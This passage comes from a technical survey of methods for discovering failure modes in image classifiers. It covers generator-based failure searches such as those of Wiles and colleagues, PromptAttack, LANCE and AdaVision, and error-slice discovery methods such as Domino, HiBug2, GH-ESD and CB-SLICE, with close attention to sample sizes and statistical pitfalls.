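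They also tried removing a bias from CLIP on Waterbirds. They compared the concepts that CLIP used for pictures with water backgrounds and with land backgrounds, kept those common to both, and held the rest constant. Accuracy on water birds on land, the worst group, rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Holding the same number of random concepts constant lowered worst-group accuracy to 0.22. An older method, in which a person picks out the land concepts, raised it to 0.60. The researchers did not report accuracy for the other two groups, so the effect on land birds on water is unclear. The procedure also needs pictures sorted by background, so an engineer would have to suspect the background first.

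Chen, Li and Peng note that their transcoders capture attention, the step that moves information between tokens, only indirectly. A person still has to name each concept, and the map does not fully capture causes. The rule for finding spurious concepts also has a gap, because it treats a concept as causal if it pushes the prediction strongly towards a class and is often active in pictures of that class. Most photographs of drakes probably show water, whichever dataset they come from, so the rule could classify water as causal instead of spurious.

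## Searching for failures with text prompts and generated images

The methods so far start from a network's features, which someone then has to put into words. A search can instead start from a written description, or prompt. A text-to-image model generates as many different pictures from the prompt as an engineer wants, and the engineer runs them through the classifier and counts the mistakes to get a failure rate for that prompt. This needs only black-box access to the classifier, and it works for scenes that few test sets contain, such as a crayfish in a net or an orange minivan in a snowy forest. But the failure rate is meaningful only if the generator draws what the prompt describes.

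### From mistakes to captions and back

Wiles and colleagues built a search that needs no list of suspected conditions. They used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and Flamingo, a model that describes pictures in words. To test a ResNet-50 on flies, the search runs as follows:

1. Draw many pictures from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier fails. An answer counts as a failure only if the classifier's three most confident labels all lie outside the fly's family of related classes.
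2. Collect the misclassified pictures and sort them by the wrong answer, so that the flies labelled "bee" form one set.
3. Within each set, group pictures that produce similar activations in a pretrained network. This step is optional, but it saves computing.
4. Have Flamingo describe each picture in several short sentences, and keep the few sentences that best fit the whole group.
5. Draw new pictures from this caption and measure the failure rate again.
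6. Shorten the caption. Try each sentence alone with the plain prompt, then drop adjectives from the best one.

For the flies labelled "bee", the caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Shortening the caption left only "it is on a flower".

Generating new images from a caption tests whether it describes a cause of the failures. If the caption names something irrelevant, such as blur, the tested model should fail on the new images no more often than on images generated from a plain caption. This gives some protection against the captioning model's mistakes. *Symbal* shows that errors in machine-written captions can recur whenever a particular visual feature is present. Bad grouping can make the search miss a failure, but it cannot make a harmless caption cause more failures.

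### How many pictures a rare error needs

Wiles and colleagues report that flies are misclassified as bees 0.72% of the time when they are on flowers, up from 0.0014%, a 497-fold increase calculated before rounding. The mistake is still rare, occurring in about one in 139 pictures of flies on flowers.

They kept drawing pictures until the classifier had made the mistake 20 times. At an error rate $p$, that takes about $20/p$ pictures:

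$$\frac{20}{0.000014}\approx 1{,}400{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20}{0.0072}\approx 2{,}800$$

Nearly all the work went into the 1.4 million baseline pictures, which are needed to estimate the ratio. An engineer who only wants to know whether flies on flowers are a problem could stop after the 2,800 pictures. Even with the baseline, the estimated ratio is imprecise. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so the true ratio could plausibly lie between about 270 and 920.

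Ratios can also mislead about which failure to fix. Crayfish in nets became 3,721 times as likely to be labelled "chainlink fence", but only 1.73% of the pictures got that label. A white envelope with a red dot became 72 times as likely to be labelled "ping-pong ball", and 75% of the pictures got that label. If the two scenes are equally common in use, the envelope causes far more errors.

### Checking against real photographs

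The generated pictures are easier to classify than ordinary photographs. The same ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set, compared with 0.48% of Imagen's flies. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen draws more typical, conservative pictures of each class. The rates are therefore useful for comparing descriptions but are a poor guide to how often the classifier will fail in use.

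To see whether the failures also occur outside Imagen's images, they searched Google for 30 photographs each of flies, flies on flowers, crayfish and crayfish in nets. The classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees and four of the crayfish in nets for chainlink fences. It never made these mistakes on the ordinary flies or crayfish. The numbers are small, but these are the predicted errors, and they occurred on real photographs.

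A larger check covered 36 other pairs of true and wrong classes. For each description, the researchers downloaded the first 100 images from Google and averaged the error rates of five ResNet-50s on them. For four of the pairs, the table compares these error rates with those on Imagen's pictures.

| Mistake and added condition | Imagen: plain | Imagen: with condition | Web: plain | Web: with condition |
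|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin as hummingbird, flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| African chameleon as agama, orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse as submarine, on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| Lighter as candle, with a flame | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The condition raised the error rate every time, though usually by a much smaller factor on web images. For 30 of the 36 pairs, however, the web images produced none of the expected errors, with or without the condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. That is a good explanation for a 1% error rate, since such an error would be absent from 100 images more than a third of the time. It cannot explain the envelope with the red dot, one of these 30 pairs, because at a 75% rate the error should have appeared about 75 times.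 Either Google returned few envelopes with red dots, or the failure depends on something in Imagen's envelopes.

The measured failure rate also depends on the generator. With DALL-E 2, another text-to-image model, the ResNet-50 labelled nine of 30 flies on flowers as bees, or 30%. When Wiles and colleagues repeated the Imagen test, counting only the classifier's top prediction, the rate was 0.58%. The results from both generators support the claim that flowers make the mistake more likely, but neither rate is a reliable estimate for real flies.

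The failures carry over between networks. Two vision transformers made the same mistake, though less often. Their bee errors rose 114-fold and 13.5-fold on flowers, to 0.023% and 0.0027%. Wiles and colleagues also collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and a second ResNet-50 with different random starting weights failed on 78% of them. Most of these errors are therefore unlike the adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues, which are specific to one set of weights.

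### Listing the conditions in advance

A search that begins with a plain prompt is limited to the kinds of images the generator tends to produce. For Persian cats mislabelled as snow leopards, the search returned the condition "the background is green", with an error rate of 0.0032%. Putting the cats in snow raised that rate to 0.016% and the total failure rate from 0.64% to 8.15%. The search missed this condition, presumably because Imagen seldom generates a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt specifies it.

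Metzen and colleagues avoid the problem by having a person list the conditions first. Their method, PromptAttack, takes a list of values for each dimension, such as colour or background, and turns every combination into a prompt. They tested it on cars, with five colours, five backgrounds and four car types, giving 100 subgroups. They generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that named the subgroup, then used CLIP to sort the images into subgroups. The rarest subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the images from the plain prompt (fewer than four images), while every subgroup made up at least 0.5% of the images from the specific prompts. A perfectly even split would give each subgroup 1%.

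The difficulty is that combinations multiply. Suppose a tester lists six conditions with five values each. That makes $5^6=15{,}625$ prompts, and 250,000 pictures at 16 per prompt. Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, gives up on covering every full combination and covers every combination of a few conditions instead. To cover every pair of values, 25 prompts are enough. Number the values of each condition from 0 to 4, and for each of the 25 choices of $a$ and $b$ write one prompt with the values

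$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b\pmod 5$$

Any two of these six numbers determine $a$ and $b$, so for any two conditions, the 25 prompts cover all 25 pairs of values. This reduces the number of pictures from 250,000 to 400. Fewer than 25 prompts would not be enough, because each prompt covers only one of the 25 pairs for any two conditions.

However, the same 25 prompts include only a fifth of the possible triples, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every triple in their tests on ImageNet classifiers.

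### Using the median to limit the damage from bad pictures

PromptAttack scores each subgroup $z$ by the median loss over 16 pictures of the true class $y$:

$$R(z)\approx\operatorname{median}_{i=1,\dots,16}\big[\,1-f_y(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $f_y(x_i)$ is the classifier's confidence in the true class for picture $x_i$. Using the median reduces the effect of pictures that do not show what the prompt describes. Suppose the prompt asks for minivans, 13 pictures show one and have a loss of 0.05, and three show an empty road and have a loss of 1. The mean loss is 0.23, which looks like a weakness in the classifier, but the median is 0.05. The median would stay at 0.05 with up to seven empty roads among the 16 pictures.

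The median also hides any failure that affects a minority of the pictures. The ResNet-50 failed on 4.11% of Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers, which would leave the median almost unchanged. PromptAttack therefore suits conditions where a classifier does badly on most pictures, while Wiles and colleagues' search is better for rare errors, if the engineer can generate enough pictures.

To test whether PromptAttack finds real errors, Metzen and colleagues built a car-or-truck classifier from CLIP and biased it towards "truck" for cars with one chosen combination of colour, background and type. They repeated this for 20 combinations, each time using PromptAttack to rank all 100 subgroups. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 images per subgroup, the results were close to perfect. Versions 2 and 2.1 did much worse because the car's colour leaked into the background or covered only part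 of the car. Cutting image generation to five steps made the images visibly worse but did little harm to the ranking, so following the prompt accurately matters more for this purpose than image quality.

The test is easy in one respect, because each planted error exactly matched an entry on the search's list, and real errors may not match an entry on any list.

### A minivan in a snowy forest

For the ImageNet tests, Metzen and colleagues looked for conditions that make classifiers mislabel minivans. They listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds, which gave 18,720 combinations. They needed 1,230 prompts to cover every combination of any three of these attributes. One of the strongest failures was a small orange minivan, seen from the rear, in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these pictures as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, a newer one,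 did so for only 1% of them, which suggests that the pictures did show minivans.

A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 generated images of orange minivans in snowy forests, seen from behind, as "snowplow", but changing only one of these conditions from the plain version did not mislead it. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the missing plow. Testing the conditions one at a time would have missed this failure, and a test set is unlikely to contain enough orange minivans in snow to reveal it.

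They then searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and chose by hand the 16 that best matched the description. The five classifiers they tested each labelled between six and eight of these as snowplows, so the failure also occurs on real photographs. ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on six of the 16 photographs but on only 1% of the generated pictures, so that low rate was misleading. To find out whether the colour matters in photographs too, a tester would need matching photographs of minivans in other colours in the same kind of snow.

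Metzen and colleagues also tested two networks on generated pictures of people, comparing only the scores for the human class and for "ape". For one description of elderly African men, one network scored "ape" higher in up to 25% of pictures. Such errors are a strong reason to test subgroups that a dataset barely covers. The researchers add that the pictures resembled one another and did not represent the whole group described in the prompt, so the network probably fails on a narrower group than the prompt suggests.

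### Matching the generator to the training data

Generated images can mislead even when they match the prompt. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results. The grass may not be the cause, because the plates that Stable Diffusion draws are nearly always empty, while those in ImageNet usually have food on them.

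To separate the two causes, Vendrow and colleagues made the generator draw plates like those in ImageNet. They used textual inversion, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and learns a new "word", a list of numbers that the generator treats like any other word in a prompt. Training adjusts these numbers until prompts containing the word reproduce the training pictures of one class. They did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy fell only from 90% on ordinary plates to 75% on plates in the grass, but it fell to 6% on empty plates. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that the missing food was responsible.

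The classifier had learned to treat food as evidence of a plate, so it mainly needed photographs of empty plates. An engineer who believed the first result would have collected photographs of plates on lawns instead.

Some pictures generated with the learned words are still wrong, so Vendrow and colleagues filter them with CLIP, once for the object and once for the condition. About 93% of plain pictures passed both filters, compared with 80% of pictures of objects "in the grass", 41% of pictures of orange objects and 30% of pictures of objects with a person. The filters may also throw out correct pictures that are hard to recognise, which are the ones a tester most wants to keep.

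They also used the learned words to compare many classifiers under 23 conditions. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary pictures were also more accurate on objects in water, but their advantage was much smaller under studio lighting. Switching to a more accurate model may therefore fix some weaknesses and leave others almost unchanged.

### Editing real photographs

Another way to hold everything else constant is to start with a real test photograph and change one thing. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model rewrites one part of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photograph to a painting). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The program discards caption edits that change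 the word for the true class, and edited pictures that match the new caption poorly.

They used 15 ImageNet classes that are known to tempt classifiers into using the surroundings.

| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Photographs rebuilt without a change | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| One random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
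| One concept changed | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

In the control (second row), passing a photograph through the generator without changing the caption barely affected accuracy, so the generator's traces alone do not explain the drop in the last row. Changes of background had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence. The method also showed that the ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled partly by the breed of dog, which the original test photographs do not reveal. Replacing the huskies with schnauzers made it miss the sled.

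Wrong labels could account for a large part of the drops, which are between 4 and 8 percentage points. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them, so about 5% of the labels may be wrong. One faulty edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Prabhu and colleagues consider such cases too rare to matter much, but a 5% error rate is large compared with drops of this size. The individual findings, such as the schnauzers, are more convincing than the averages because an engineer can check the pictures.

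Some edits changed more of the image than the new caption called for. When the language model replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. A classifier that failed on that picture might have failed because of any of these three changes.

### Searching web photographs with a person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that searches existing images instead of generating new ones. A person types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching images from LAION-5B. The person marks a few as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the text with the failures, so it returns images that fit the description and resemble earlier mistakes. A small classifier, retrained after every round, moves the likely failures to the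 top of the list. The language model GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

Users found that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and that ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, predicted "microwave" whenever a photograph showed a kitchen worktop. Gao and colleagues then tested 30 descriptions of such failures, covering six ImageNet classes, on photographs that the users had not seen. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47% of these photographs, compared with 1.33% of photographs retrieved with "a photo of" and the class name. A ResNet-50 that the users had never tested failed on 56.93% of photographs matching the descriptions, compared with 15.7% for the plain prompt.

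They also compared AdaVision with Domino, a method that groups the errors in an existing test set and captions each group automatically. ViT-H/14 failed on only 7% to 9% of new photographs that matched Domino's captions, and many of those captions made no sense or did not mention the class. People are apparently good at noticing which feature the failures share, and they can revise a description when new photographs contradict it.

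Gao and colleagues point out that their failure rates are orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. That is true of specific errors such as the bee error, but the total failure rate of 4.11% for flies on flowers would be a fairer comparison. The two studies also differ in their classifiers, how they count errors and where their pictures come from.

This approach requires a person's time for every model and every class. LAION-5B also has few useful images for fields such as medicine or satellite imaging, and retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex. The approach would work poorly for finding orange minivans in snowy forests if the collection held only a handful of such images.

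### Feature trees and written requirements

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas and tests models against written requirements. One requirement for a driving model is, in effect, that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. The tester also makes a tree of features that should make no difference, such as the colour and type of the vehicle in front.

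SeFaR starts with 100 pictures for which the model meets the requirement. An image-editing model changes one feature in each picture, ten times over, and SeFaR keeps the edits that make the model break the requirement. A vision-language model compares each of these edited pictures with its original and describes the difference. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, then goes one level deeper into the branches of its tree of features that caused failures. It can also add branches for features missing from the original tree, such as the colour teal, which it found among the failures.

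Mozumder and colleagues tried this on a driving model, a NASA rover that avoids cones and pedestrians, and a model that finds big rocks on Mars. According to other image models used as judges, the condition that triggers the requirement still held in 93.4% of the edited pictures. On average, the models broke the requirement in 16.3% of the tests. This average leaves out combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures, such as background changes under four of the driving requirements, so it overstates how often an arbitrary edit causes a failure.

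For the requirement about the vehicle in front, green vehicles caused failures in 39.7% of tests, blue vehicles in 11.3%, trucks in 10.5% and green trucks in 25.5%. Another requirement is that the car must not steer left when it is already in the leftmost lane. Changes in lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changes to traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the model more vulnerable. But green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general, so a tester cannot assume that a combination is worse than each change alone.

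The driving model was trained on simulated images, so some failures may come from the editing model's different visual style rather than the feature it changed. Some requirements held under every background edit, which suggests that editing alone does not always cause failures. A control like the one in *LANCE*, which uses images rebuilt without any change, would directly measure the effect of editing alone.

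SeFaR's predecessor, RBT4DNN (2025), generates images that satisfy a requirement but does not systematically vary the features the requirement doesn't specify. CNS-Bench (2025) measures classifiers' robustness to gradually increasing changes. Other recent searches target models that take both images and text.

### Choosing between the searches

| Search | Who or what proposes the conditions | Where the pictures come from |
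|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Captions of the model's own mistakes | Imagen |
| Metzen and colleagues | A person's list of values | Stable Diffusion |
| Vendrow and colleagues | A person's prompts | Stable Diffusion, with a learned word for each class |
| Prabhu and colleagues | A language model that edits captions | Edited test photographs |
| Gao and colleagues | A person, with suggestions from GPT-3 | Web photographs |
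| Mozumder and colleagues | A person's tree, which the tool can extend | Edited pictures, some of them generated |

An open-ended search is useful when nobody knows what might go wrong, because it can find conditions that no one thought of. However, it favors the kinds of images the generator tends to produce, and finding no failures is little evidence that the model has none. A specified search, which tests a list of conditions, suits a product with known operating conditions, such as a vehicle that must work in every kind of weather. It covers the listed conditions evenly, and engineers can repeat it on every new version of the model, but it never tests anything missing from the list. An engineer could run the open-ended search first, add what it finds to the list, and then run the specified search on combinations of the listed conditions.

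### Signs that the generator is at fault

The generator may draw the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures, ten for each of 200 classes. In 3.95% the object did not match the label, and in 1.45% it did not even belong to the right family. That second figure is three times the ResNet-50's failure rate on plain flies, so for some classes the generator's errors could account for every apparent failure. Adding conditions to the prompt can make this worse. Asked for a fly on a flower, a generator trained on web photographs might sometimes draw a bee, and a classifier that labeled the picture "bee" would then be right. Looking at the 20 misclassified pictures takes a few minutes and shows whether the generator or the classifier was wrong. Running a second classifier is quicker, but if both fail, they may share the same fault.

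The generator may also draw the right object but get the rest of the prompt wrong. In one of the strongest failures Metzen and colleagues found, Stable Diffusion took "lightning" to mean a well-lit scene. In another, the prompt mentioned people, but many pictures had none. The classifiers did fail on those pictures, but not because of what the prompt described. *MetaLogic* (2025) tested newer generators, including Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, with pairs of prompts that differ in grammar but mean the same thing. The two pictures disagreed in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the kind of rewording, with objects missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. These prompts were deliberately logical and more awkward than "a fly on a flower", but the result is a good reason to reword a prompt and check whether the failure persists.

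Switching to a newer generator may not solve the problem. Metzen and colleagues got worse results from later versions of Stable Diffusion, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce useful training images. Testers who change generators should therefore first repeat a test with planted errors.

Some generated images match the prompt but show things that hardly ever occur in reality. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, while only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature. A classifier that fails on blue crayfish has a real weakness, but it matters less than the generated images suggest.

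If a failure appears in generated pictures but not in photographs, the generator may have caused it, or the tester may have checked too few photographs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a tester needs about $3/p$ photographs, where $p$ is the expected error rate. For an error that affects 75% of generated pictures, four photographs are enough, so finding no errors in 30 well-matched photographs means that the generator probably caused the failure. For flies that the classifier calls bees in 0.72% of pictures, the tester would need more than 400 photographs of flies on flowers to draw the same conclusion from finding no errors.

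## Finding failures in the data already at hand

Before searching for new failures, an engineer can study the mistakes the model already makes. This takes only some labelled data, the model's answers and a way to work out what the mistakes have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives a medical example. Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors typically insert as treatment. These models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal. Datasets may not record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so the engineer can't look up the error rate for that group.

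### Defining an error slice

Slice discovery methods search labelled data for such groups automatically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual definition, in which a group $S$ is an error slice if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(u)\mid u\in S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(u)\big]>\tau$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the loss on item $u$, and $\tau$ is a threshold the engineer chooses. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the left side is the difference in error rates that Wiles and colleagues used, except that the baseline is all the data instead of one class. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the rest of the data, which gives a larger gap. If the slice makes up a share $p$ of the data, its gap to the overall average is $1-p$ times its gap to the rest.

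The set of all the model's mistakes satisfies the formula, but it is no use to an engineer unless those mistakes also share a describable property. The data should also be separate from the training set. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes left there reveal little about new inputs.

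Eyuboglu and colleagues draw on published cases to identify three common causes of error slices. The slice may be rare in the training data, the model may rely on a spurious feature, or many of the slice's labels may be wrong. If the labels are wrong, some of the model's apparent errors may be correct answers.

### Domino: grouping similar mistakes

Domino starts by computing a CLIP embedding of each picture. It then assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model answers. It fits the groups by maximising

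$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. If $\gamma$ were 0, the groups would depend only on how the pictures look. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups whose members share the same kind of mistake, even if they look less alike.

To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what is unusual about the group. It then picks, from several thousand phrases, the one whose embedding best matches this difference. Domino needs only black-box access to the model.

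Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known error slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the right slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on what caused the errors.

A much simpler method, sorting the pictures by true class and model answer, did better when the model relied on a misleading correlation. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be those without drains, and sorting already groups them together. An engineer should try this sorting before any clustering.

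Domino's descriptions can also be useless. When Gao and colleagues compared Domino with AdaVision, they had to leave out three of even its coherent captions, including "a photo of munitions and broom", because they found no related pictures in LAION-5B.

### Jain and colleagues: one direction per class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) replaced the clusters with a single direction for each class. They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, on held-out pictures from the class to separate the CLIP embeddings of those the model got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and the further a picture lies along it, the harder that picture should be for the model.

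The same direction can rank captions. If $r$ is the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and $c$ is the embedding of a more specific one, the method scores

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|_2}$$

so that only the added detail counts. The support vector machine's accuracy on pictures outside its own training set shows how consistent the failures are. If the mistakes have nothing simple in common, it can't predict them.

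To test the method, Jain and colleagues trained a model to judge age from faces, using data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the pictures that the method flagged. In another test, they removed many of the training pictures of one animal or object from each of 20 broader categories, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". Given one caption for each of the five members of a category, the method ranked the member with pictures removed as hardest in 80% of categories, compared with 20% for guessing.

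They also applied it to a model that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Of the pictures without effusion, 38% were taken from the front, a position that doctors can use for patients too ill to stand. These pictures accounted for 55% of the mistakes and 60% of the flagged pictures. The error rate for the whole class was 12.6%, so the model was wrong on about 18% of the pictures taken from the front and 9% of the others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may use the position to judge whether the patient is healthy. But pictures taken from the front are also usually less clear, which may be the cause.

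Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction per class can capture only the most prominent failure. If a model misses both black dogs and wet dogs, the method may find one group or a blend of the two.

### Naming the properties first

Newer methods first list properties in words and then look for errors, so every slice comes with a description. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) blame the incoherent slices of earlier methods on CLIP's embedding space, which mixes unrelated properties. Their tool asks a GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, partly by showing it pairs of pictures and asking how they differ. The GPT model then tags every picture, and the tool computes the tested model's accuracy for every combination of tags.

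The number of tag combinations grows quickly, as it did with the prompts that Metzen and colleagues combined. Adding a tag can only make a slice smaller, so once a combination has fewer than ten pictures, HiBug2 drops it and everything more specific. It can't drop combinations with good accuracy, because they may contain a smaller group with very bad accuracy. For slices with four tags, dropping the small combinations made the search about 510 times faster than brute force.

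Chen and colleagues defined an error slice as a slice with accuracy at least 0.2 below the model's overall accuracy. For pictures of just five bear species, they found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that links images and text. A thousand overlapping slices are too many to act on, and some of the smallest may be due to chance. If a model is right on 78% of pictures, ten pictures chosen at random have about a 5% chance of containing five or more mistakes, enough to count as an error slice.

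GH-ESD extends the approach to object detectors, which have to locate every car or bicycle in a picture. A description of the whole picture helps little here, because a detector may find one car and miss another. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by clustering false and missed detections, each taken together with its surroundings. In one example, a detector labelled three barrels as a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar.

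GH-ESD instead writes each suspected weakness as a sentence, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model suggests some of these from general knowledge and derives others from captions of the data. A vision-language model judges whether each sentence fits each object, and GH-ESD converts its confidence into a score between 0 and 1. It keeps a suspected weakness if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises. For example, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected a suspected weakness on very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

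To test for a trend, GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, fits a line within each of many small windows and uses the steepest slope, so a chance cluster of errors in one window could pass the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test with a significance threshold, and it performed about equally well.

Three researchers defined the 21 kinds of detection error in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labeling it. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74% matched a known kind of error, and together they covered 90% of the known kinds. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71% of the known kinds. A language model judged the matches. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' answers with correct ones wherever a mistake fell outside the known kinds.

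### Slices made from the model's own concepts

In all of these methods, the words come from a second model, which may describe something that the tested model ignores. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by studying concept bottleneck models. Such a network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. An engineer can change one concept and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE scores each concept $i$ on each misclassified picture by

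$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $\hat y$ is the model's set of class probabilities. The subscripts mark the probabilities after the concept is set to absent (0) or present (1), and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores and clusters the model's mistakes by its predictions for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that, when changed, do most to move pictures out of the cluster.

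On Waterbirds, this gave a more precise diagnosis than "wrong background". In one slice, the model called land birds water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data were water birds. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the water alone did not cause the mistakes.

The drawback is that someone must supply the concepts and train a concept bottleneck model. If the deployed model is an ordinary network, the engineer is again studying a substitute for it, as with the robust networks that Singla and colleagues used.

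Most of these comparisons use Precision@10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice. The scores depend heavily on the set-up:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues' detection benchmark | Waterbirds, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Waterbirds, as tested by Konforti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | not tested | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 | not tested | 0.25 |
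| GH-ESD | 0.73 | 1.00 | not tested |
| CB-SLICE | not tested | not tested | 0.83 |

Domino was perfect in one study of Waterbirds and mediocre in the other. The last column is for a concept bottleneck model, but Domino did no better on an ordinary network, scoring 0.53. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation pictures from the training set, where unusual pairings of bird and background are rare, unlike in Waterbirds' official validation set. If so, these methods work best when someone has already collected enough examples of the failure, which an engineer looking for an unknown failure can't count on.

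### Patterns that arise by chance

A method that checks thousands of groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors are random. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a safeguard called JANUS. It splits the data into two parts. On the first, it compares the error rates of examples with and without each yes/no property, such as "the question is long". It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the examples and repeats the comparison, which shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. JANUS tests the properties with convincingly large gaps on the second part, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

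One test of JANUS used Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, on questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. JANUS confirmed that long chains of lookups caused errors. The error rate was 65% for long chains and 7.5% for short ones. On two public benchmarks, an older tool called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested.

That does not mean the benchmarks contained no real patterns. With only 115 to 160 questions per test, JANUS would confirm a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A standard statistical correction for multiple tests confirmed the same patterns and, in simulations, produced fewer false ones. What matters most for an engineer is therefore to keep some data back for checking, and to have enough of it. New pictures are also the only way to check a description, because one that fits a slice well may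 still name a group on which the model does fine, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

### Starting with the data or with an attack

Slices consist of real inputs, so an engineer can rule out an image generator as the cause of the failure. The data also shows how common a slice is and how much fixing it would reduce errors. In the X-ray example, lowering the error rate for pictures taken from the front to that of the others would cut the error rate for the whole class from 12.6% to about 9%. An attack provides no such estimate. Pasting a traffic light next to a bee exposes a weakness, but it doesn't show how often a camera will see the two together. The frequencies in a dataset are useful only if the dataset resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

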